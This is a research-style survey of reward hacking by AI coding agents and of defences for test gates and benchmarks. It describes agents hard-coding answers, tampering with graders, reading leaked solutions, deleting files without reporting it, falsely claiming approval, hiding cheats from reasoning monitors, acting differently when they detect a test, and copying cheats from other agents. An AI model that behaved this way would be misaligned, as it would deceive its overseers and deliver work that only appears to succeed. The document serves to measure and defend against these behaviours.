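An advantage of a continuous score is that some values can be recognized as impossibly good. A kernel has to read its inputs from memory and write its output back, and the hardware limits how fast it can do this. For example, a kernel that adds two one-gigabyte arrays has to read two gigabytes and write one. On a processor that moves three terabytes per second, that takes at least a millisecond. If the timer shows 0.2 milliseconds, either the kernel did not do the addition or the timer is wrong.

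Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, calculated a physical limit of this kind for 59 KernelBench problems. Their check flagged any kernel whose running time was more than 10% below the limit. It rarely caught cheating kernels, because most were still slower than the limit. The fastest legitimate kernels in their experiments averaged 3.91 times the speed of PyTorch, while the limit averaged 7.46 times. A typical kernel could therefore skip almost half of its work without running faster than the limit.

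A model judge that read the code caught many more cheats, including kernels that returned a stored constant or left out a step of the calculation. Without any filtering, the best agent's average speed-up would have been 5.34× instead of 2.85×. The filters also removed working kernels that only called PyTorch's own library, because the researchers wanted to test the writing of new kernels. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more direct cheat by OpenAI's o3 model. When asked for a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it.

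### Faster alone, no faster in use

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which preceded SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured how often a better score brought no real benefit. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the agent saw only how fast its kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how much data the model processed per second during training (its training throughput). On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a limited set of cases, and the researchers scored its program on the full private set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each searched for 100 steps, three times per task.

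A run counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the private one did not. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs.

These rates include kernels that did not cheat. A kernel that makes no difference to the full model's speed will measure slightly slower than the original about half the time because of noise, and it then counts as reward hacking if it was faster in isolation. A kernel that crashes in the full model also counts. Whatever the cause, a team that accepted kernels based on their isolated speed would have gained nothing from nearly three runs in four. KernelBench also tests only the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Training needs a backward pass too, to work out how the network's weights should change, so a kernel that cannot support one may pass the benchmark and still be useless for training.

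The mismatch grew as the search went on. After 10 steps, the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps the difference was 57.8 points, so at most 42.2% of tasks can have had a real gain by then. (The abstract calls the two figures rates of reward hacking, but the body defines them as this difference.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the genuine improvements and that later steps increasingly find exploits. Hari and colleagues observed that once an agent had cheated on a problem, its later attempts tended to copy the cheat, which is one way this can happen. The growing difference is a good reason to time the full model at intervals and stop the search when that measurement stops improving.

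### Asking the agent to review its own search

Zhao and colleagues also tested a simple remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the agent reads the history of its search, including the code changes and scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it thinks so, a warning goes into the prompts for later steps. In three versions, each step had a fixed chance of triggering a review. In a fourth, the agent reviewed its search whenever the visible score beat the previous best. The table gives the share of runs with a visible gain but no real one.

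| When the agent reviews its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score appears to succeed on kernels and fail on ALE-Bench. But the random-review results make the kernel result doubtful. A 15% chance of review apparently helped a great deal while 10% and 20% did nothing, and it is hard to see why. Differences between runs that are unrelated to the reviews are a more likely explanation, and they could also account for part of the 19-point fall in the last row. The ALE-Bench figures are even less reliable because they come from only 10 problems.

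Even a good reviewer would have limited influence here, because the search kept choosing candidates by their visible scores. Some failures are also hard to spot by rereading the code. An agent might notice that its kernel skips a step, but a scheduling program that happens to suit the visible cases may contain nothing suspicious.

Telling agents not to cheat is no more reliable. Hari and colleagues added such instructions to four agents built on GPT-5 mini. Cheating attempts fell in two of them (from 9 to 1 and from 35 to 19) and rose in the other two (from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95).

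Selecting on a measurement the agent cannot see looks more promising. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's code and kept the versions whose solutions did best on hidden data. Kernels were not among the tasks used for selection. The researchers afterwards tested the agents on 38 pairings of a kernel with a model's training loop. They counted a pairing as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster alone but crashed in training or lost over half of its speed-up there. Reward hacking fell from 21 pairings (55%) for the original agent to 12 (32%) for the last version. The researchers do not know which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is a reminder, added to every code-writing prompt, that private data would decide the score, so prompting may explain part of the improvement.

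### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's public embarrassment in February 2025 had already shown how badly a speed score can mislead. The Tokyo company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch code into kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors, and then evolved them for speed. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but the abstract of its paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that the system had sped up 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks by a median of 1.52×, and a few operations by 50× or more.

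Sakana had published the kernels, and outsiders who examined them failed to confirm the claimed gains. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who looked through some of the kernels with noticing that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check. A kernel that avoids this check can be very fast because it does not have to compute the right answer.

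Sakana confirmed the fault and said the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company apologised, tightened its evaluation code and promised a revised paper, according to the copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results suggested a gain of 10% to 100%, as summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

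Later measurements are consistent with that estimate. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran Sakana's newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49×. Some of the cheating kernels had fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×. Hari and colleagues had a language model read kernels from Sakana's original archive for 57 problems. For each problem, it started with the fastest kernel and moved to the next fastest whenever it rejected one. It accepted a kernel for 52 problems, and these kernels averaged a 1.13× speed-up by Sakana's own timings.

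The median in the original abstract was a much better guide than the headline claim, because a few exploits barely move a median. If 95 kernels have a 1.5× speed-up and five fake ones have 100×, the mean is 6.4× but the median is still 1.5×.

### Stricter benchmarks

Flaws in KernelBench itself were part of the problem. Lange and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, found problems in about 40 of its tasks. Some had an inefficient reference version that was easy to beat. In others, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them, or varied so little that a kernel could ignore much of its input.

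Lange and colleagues built a replacement, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting values, times it in more than one way and covers the backward pass. On these tasks, their system reached speed-ups of up to 2.5× in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass. They also used language models to screen kernels for errors before the hardware tests. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets where guessing would score 50%. This screening saves hardware time, but it is too inaccurate to decide what a gate accepts.

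The usual correctness check is still loose, since it runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one size and accepts any output close enough to the reference's. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) applied twelve stricter checks to 2,638 AI-written kernels that had already passed a public system's own tests, and 39.5% were broken regardless of the tolerance chosen. The checks detect faults such as answers that change from run to run, failures when the input changes size, and finite outputs where the correct answer is infinity. Some of these faults are harmless in a particular program, such as one whose inputs never change size, but become bugs when somebody reuses the kernel elsewhere.

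### Twice as fast alone, slower in use

Even a correct, honestly timed kernel can slow a program down. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, and normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, takes 10 of them. An agent writes a kernel that does this in 5 milliseconds, a 2× speed-up when measured in isolation.

The new kernel needs its data in a different order in memory, which the isolated test supplies but the full model does not. The program therefore has to rearrange the data before and after the kernel runs, which takes 3 milliseconds each time. PyTorch's compiler had also merged the old normalisation with the next operation. It cannot do this with the new kernel, and losing the merge adds 2 milliseconds. The step now takes 100 − 5 + 6 + 2 = 103 milliseconds, so the speed-up of the whole program is 100/103, or 0.97×.

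More generally, let *f* be the share of the original running time that the operation takes, *s* the kernel's isolated speed-up, and *c* the extra time it causes elsewhere, as a share of the original total. Then

whole-program speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s* + *c*).

Here *f* is 0.1, *s* is 2 and *c* is 0.08. The program gets slower whenever *c* is greater than *f*(1 − 1/*s*), which is 0.05 here. With no overhead, the kernel would make the program only about 5% faster, and an infinitely fast kernel would give only a 1.11× speedup.

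Developers still often report speed-ups for functions timed in isolation. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used AI to speed up two functions of Geant4, a particle simulation toolkit, by 13.78× and 23.54×. They followed good practice by including the time spent converting and moving data, but they assumed that the full simulation would get faster and left measuring it to future work. If the first function took 5% of the simulation's running time, speeding it up would make the whole simulation at most 4.9% faster.

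A gate for the normalisation kernel should therefore time the whole training step, although noise means this can require many timed steps. Suppose step times have a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. With 20 timed steps for each version, the difference in averages has a standard error of about 0.6 milliseconds, so the 3-millisecond slowdown is easy to see. Detecting a real gain of 1 millisecond equally clearly would take nine times as many steps, or 180 for each version. An isolated test needs far fewer, because a saving of 5 milliseconds out of 10 is easy to see. It makes sense to use the isolated test to discard slow kernels and to time the full step only for the rest.

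## EvilGenie, Gray Swan and HoneyBench: how often agents cheat

How much protection a gate needs depends partly on how often agents try to cheat it. Several benchmarks measure this, and their rates range from under 1% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of the variation comes from how each benchmark defines cheating and how strongly its tasks tempt agents to cheat.

### EvilGenie's three detectors

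EvilGenie (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025) is a benchmark designed to make cheating easy. Its 154 tasks are hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. For each task, the agent gets ten minutes and a folder with the problem, an unfinished solution file, the visible test cases and the script that runs them. The agent can read and change all four files, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests.

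The researchers looked for cheating in three ways. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed every visible case but failed a held-out one. They also flagged any change to the test files. Finally, a model judge read the problem and the finished program and classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack, or a "heuristic" solution, which gets many cases right without solving the problem. One heuristic program ran a proper search on small inputs but printed 0 for all large ones. The researchers then read 27 suspicious programs themselves.

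On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers once, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times. Google's Gemini CLI edited the test script once, though its program was correct. Claude Code also gave heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the problems.

The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer, but the test accepted only one arbitrary pair. Each agent hard-coded answers for between two and four of these nine problems. It is debatable whether this counts as cheating, since a program that solved the problem as written had almost no chance of passing some of the tests.

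### Why the held-out tests added little

Two of the seven judge models, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet, made no errors on the problems with sound tests. The held-out tests wrongly flagged some honest programs and missed some that cheated. Of the fourteen programs that passed only the visible tests, four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs also passed the held-out tests. At least two of its hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so comparing the two scores could not flag them.

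The judges' perfect record rests on very few cases. They read the work of Codex and Claude Code, which together hard-coded answers to only four of the sound problems. A judge that misses half of all cheats would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Apart from some spot checks, the researchers also assumed that a program was legitimate if no detector flagged it, so a cheat that every detector missed would not count as an error.

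SpecBench's held-out tests revealed much more than EvilGenie's, but the two results are compatible. EvilGenie draws its held-out cases at random from the same pool as the visible ones. Each of its programs solves one small problem and is short enough for a judge to read in full. SpecBench's held-out tests combine features, in programs thousands of lines long. The two studies also use the tests for different purposes. Gabor and colleagues wanted to identify cheats, so an honest program that fails a held-out test is a false alarm. A gate only has to reject bad code, which includes the four honest programs that failed. On the sound problems, no hard-coded program passed the held-out tests, so a gate using those tests would have rejected them all.

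Judges also do worse when they have more to read. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, contains logs of 169 research-agent runs, averaging 264 commands each. In a typical run, the judge has to find a single cheating command. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of flagged commands that were cheats with the share of cheats that were flagged.) A gate has an easier task, because it only has to detect whether a run contains a cheat. Still, a judge that does well on contest problems may do much worse on logs this long.

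### Tests that contradict the instructions

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published at about the same time as EvilGenie, detects cheating without a judge. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions or each other. For example, the instructions might ask for a list sorted from smallest to largest while a test expects the reverse. A program can pass that test only by breaking the instructions, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

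The rule is simple to apply, but it also counts as cheating some behaviour that people might want. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld point out that many of the cheats were corrections to wrong tests. The agents had instructions not to change the tests, but without those instructions a programmer might welcome the corrections.

In 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, working as full agents, cheated on around 0% and 5% of the altered LiveCodeBench problems, respectively. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models, which cheated on between 78% and 100% of the tasks. The same four models cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie's tasks. Roth et al. call hard-coding contradictory tests "a reflex for capable coding models". That may be right, but an agent told to make the tests pass may also reasonably conclude that the tests show what the user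 wants. Neither benchmark now distinguishes current models very well, because nearly all of them score close to one extreme on each.

### An open folder of answers

Roth and colleagues built their own benchmark to avoid relying on a judge. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and added a folder to each with the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software logs every access to these files. The researchers varied how much the agent's instructions revealed about the leak. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

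| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Hint at a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

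The vague warning in the second column roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Roth and colleagues consider it the most realistic condition, because a gate's owner can forbid cheating in general but cannot name a flaw that nobody has found yet. Specific bans worked much better, but not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, and its reasoning was that running the files did not count as reading them.

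A log of file access is reliable evidence that an agent opened the files, but weaker evidence that it cheated. The note that came with the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. One run with no warning counts as a hack even though Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The log also misses any cheating that does not involve the folder, so the rates could understate cheating overall. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. With the vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, which suggests that many agents found the folder while exploring rather than turning to it as a last resort.

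Ordinary test environments also contain flaws that nobody planted. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models tried to pass 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without solving them. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), despite having no access to the code that checks the answers. The models were told to look for shortcuts, so this figure measures how often agents can cheat when they try, rather than how often they would cheat without being told to.

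### Rates at the end of 2026

The safety company Gray Swan tests a larger group of 20 current models for uninvited reward hacking in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened to the public at the start of December 2026. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. In the table, the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest come from the tracker itself.

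| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than dishonestly passing a test as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Faisal adds that each variant of a scenario ran five times. With one variant per scenario, that makes 125 runs, and a single run is 0.8% of them. The true number must be somewhat different, because 1.1% of 125 is not a whole number. Even so, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could amount to a handful of runs, while the gap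 between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for that.

An average cheating rate can also hide differences between scenarios that matter for a promotion gate. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others averages 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If a team's work resembles that one scenario, the first agent will probably cheat on it every time.

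Rates from real work are harder to find. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from her own organisation, Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents merged changes without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. At these rates, a company running 1,000 sessions a day should expect about 20 severe cases of each daily. A gate can prevent false claims of approval from doing damage by reading the reviewer's verdict directly.

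Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### When the agent knows it is in a test

All these benchmarks assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. A small experiment from November 2026 casts doubt on this for at least one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs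 without it and 53% with it.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results "very tentative". It used one added sentence, chosen because it seemed the most telling, in one environment where the model was already known to cheat. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which called the model paranoid. The added sentence may also have worked as a warning, much like the vague one that halved the cheating rate for most models in Roth and colleagues' experiment. That would not explain why Fable 5.1 ignored the sentence.

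If the effect is real, low scores on this kind of benchmark are hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test without being told will behave better on the test than in real use. HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark from the same group, provides similar evidence. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of its runs, mostly in two environments, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary Terminal Bench task that had a flawed grader and no planted temptation. As far as peralice can tell, it exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding planted traps. In some HoneyBench runs that looked like false alarms, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The two models score the same on Gray Swan, so even their ranking depends on the benchmark.

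Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that its models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not reported whether those choices made the model look better or worse, which anyone relying on the audit would want to know.

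### Working for the score

An agent that behaves better when it expects to be measured may be reward-seeking, meaning it pursues a high score and does the real task only as far as that helps. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests this fairly directly. In one of its eight settings, the model learns before answering a multiple-choice question that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and a reward-seeking model picks that answer.

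They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, often in mathematics and programming. In every pair, the trained model gamed its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%. The increase was much larger in coding settings than elsewhere. Part of the increase arose because the models without this training sometimes got too little done to have an opportunity to cheat. Giving the models a way to abandon the task, or telling them which feature of it not to exploit, reduced the behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it.

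A single sentence can make coding agents much more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which a program could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents given no example to copy, 4 out of 68 cheated. Among agents who also had no example but read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated. Most promotion gates work the way that sentence describes, and many agents' instructions probably contain something like it.

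### When the detector becomes the target

Goodhart's law can also apply to a detector. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor read the reasoning a model writes as it works towards an answer. The monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks, but once its verdict became part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

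Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to hide their cheating even when the penalty covers only their final actions and not their reasoning, and that the hidden cheating carries over to new tasks.

A promotion gate can have this effect without any training. Suppose a judge reads each agent's reasoning and rejects the candidate if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An agent that tries again after each rejection will eventually produce a cheat with nothing incriminating in its reasoning, which the gate will accept. It is safer to keep the judge out of the accept-or-reject decision and use its reports to find and repair flaws in the tests. The gate will then sometimes pass a candidate even though the agent admitted to cheating in its reasoning, so a person should review those candidates before they ship.

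If an agent's notes don't mention cheating, that is only weak evidence that it didn't cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open models with a reward for passing tests and no penalty on their reasoning. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the confirmed cheats in two of the models and nearly all of them in the other two.

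### Keeping the verdict out of reach

Some cheats need no detector, because a gate can make them useless by computing the verdict where the candidate cannot alter it. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of grading the same programs. The default grader ran the candidate's code inside the testing program and loaded files the candidate supplied, so a candidate could interfere with how the result was decided or reported. The strict grader ran the candidate in a separate process, took only its returned values and compared them with the right answers itself. When the models had read descriptions of the flaws, training raised the pass rate under the default grader for all four models, but the pass rate under the strict grader stayed near zero, which means almost all of the gain came from tampering.

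For the discount-code change from the first section, this means running the shop's program in one container, sending it test orders and reading back the prices. A second container holds the expected prices, compares them with the returned prices and records the result. Because the expected prices never enter the first container, the code can't do what o3 did on its kernel task, where the right answer was in the same running program. Each run loads the tests from protected storage, so editing a copy has no effect. For most teams, the main work is rewriting tests, because ordinary test suites often run in the same process as the code they test.

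Isolation protects the comparison of a program's output with the expected answer, but it doesn't stop the program from hard-coding answers to known test cases. Two of Hu and colleagues' models passed some tasks under the strict grader, mainly in this way. Held-out tests catch such programs but do little against tampering if the candidate can also tamper with the held-out run, so a gate needs both isolation and held-out tests.

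### Cheats that spread between agents

Agents that work in teams read each other's code, so a single false accept can lead to more. Vaid gave teams of agents a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to get past the tests. A gate should therefore remove rejected cheats from anything other agents will read, instead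 of just labelling them.

A warning from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule worked well if it came early. After such a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

Models vary widely in how often they copy a cheat they have seen, and their ranking changes between experiments. In Vaid's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model tested was susceptible. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed cheats in up to 85% of its submissions after seeing a teammate's, and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. The experiments used different model versions and different cheats. Hu and colleagues' example looked like ordinary testing infrastructure, which may have made it easier to copy without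 much thought.

Vaid's rates are probably near the top of the range, because no honest program could pass the faulty test. Repairing the test would have removed the reason to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. When the record included a note that the test was wrong, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, it fell only from 95% to 81%.

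## SWE-Bench Pro: faulty tests and how to strengthen them

A promotion gate that hides its tests and protects its verdict can still be wrong if the tests are faulty. The best-documented example is SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks that Scale AI built as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended it to other developers in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation five months later after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

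### Tests written for one fix

Both benchmarks take their tasks from old pull requests and grade the agent's patch with the developers' own tests, which the agent has not seen. The patch must pass all of them. Some of these tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The others passed both before and after the fix, and check that the agent's patch has not broken anything else.

This is an easy way to get realistic tasks, but the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix. Suppose the engineer at the online shop had corrected the expiry time of discount codes by adding a function called `expiry_in_zone`, with a test that calls it by name. An agent might put the same calculation inside an existing function. The codes would expire at the right moment, but the test would fail because `expiry_in_zone` would not exist.

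OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task asks for diagrams that show type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three faults in one function, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

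The same problem affects companies that compare versions of an agent using private test sets built from their own merged pull requests. Private code is less likely to have leaked into training data, but its tests are no less likely to reject a correct solution that differs from the merged one.

### What the audits found

Software engineers had already screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. For the February audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The tests demanded particular implementation details in 35.5% and checked features missing from the description in 18.8%, while the other 5.1% had assorted problems.

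The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was almost nothing left to measure. (Leaked answers were the other reason OpenAI gave for dropping the benchmark.)

SWE-Bench Pro followed the same pattern more quickly, with the best score on its 731 public tasks rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the subsequent audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined each one in its code repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the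 benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

| Fault | Example for the discount codes | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A test calls `expiry_in_zone`, a name the agent could not know | False reject |
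| Underspecified prompt | The tests also expect an email on the day before expiry, which nobody asked for | False reject |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt says midnight and the tests expect noon | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | Every test customer lives in the server's time zone | False accept |

A misleading prompt can also cause a false accept, because an agent that ignores the request and fits its code to the tests will pass.

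The top score suggests that the faulty tests do not simply make models look worse than they are, even though most of the fault categories cause false rejects. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. Even if the best model solved all of those, it also passed about 105 broken ones. Low coverage was the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks whose main fault tends to reject correct work. Some will be lucky or educated guesses, because a sensible function name is often the one the developers chose. Others may come from memory. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 carried a footnote about signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro.

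Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI published its conclusion without the label for each task, so nobody else can recalculate scores without the broken tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. A company could do the same for an internal gate with little extra work, since it needs those records anyway to repair the tests.

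Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had audited SWE-Bench Pro in May. According to VentureBeat, it randomly drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of runs and rejected a correct one in 24%. These must be shares of all runs, because they add up to the one-third of verdicts that Datacurve considered wrong. The error rates that matter to a gate's owner are higher: if half of the runs passed, 17% of accepted patches were wrong and 37% of correct patches were rejected.

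Datacurve also reported two problems with the benchmark's setup. SWE-Bench Pro left the version history in the agent's working environment, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the original fix from it in more than 12% of the runs reviewed. The benchmark's instructions also told agents not to modify any tests. Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in 28% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs, compared with over 80% on DeepSWE, which had no such rule. Datacurve attributes the difference to the instruction, though DeepSWE's tasks are also several times larger, which could encourage testing too. A team that forbids tampering with tests should still say that writing new ones is welcome.

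### Adding tests

The obvious remedy for low coverage is more tests. EvalPlus generated them for HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems, and UTBoost later did the same for SWE-bench. In a manual audit called SWE-Bench+, one agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% when researchers excluded patches that had passed only because of weak tests or leaked solutions. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history before presenting its own method.

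The hard part of adding tests is knowing the right output for each new input. The usual approach is to run the developers' solution and record its output. But that solution contains arbitrary choices, such as the wording of an error message, and a test that records them will reject good code written differently, so tests added to prevent false accepts end up causing false rejects. A difference from the developers' solution is often not enough to show that a patch is wrong. PatchDiff is a tool that looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. Reviewers could confirm that the agent was wrong in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined, and could not decide either way about most of the others.

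ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, screens out tests that check nothing. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an agent wrote the tests, and each had to pass on the real program and fail on a dummy. Weak tests can still get through, because a test that checks only whether the program prints something will fail on a dummy that prints nothing. Vetto's revised set of 50 tasks adds controls for duplicate tests, fairness and ease of cheating.

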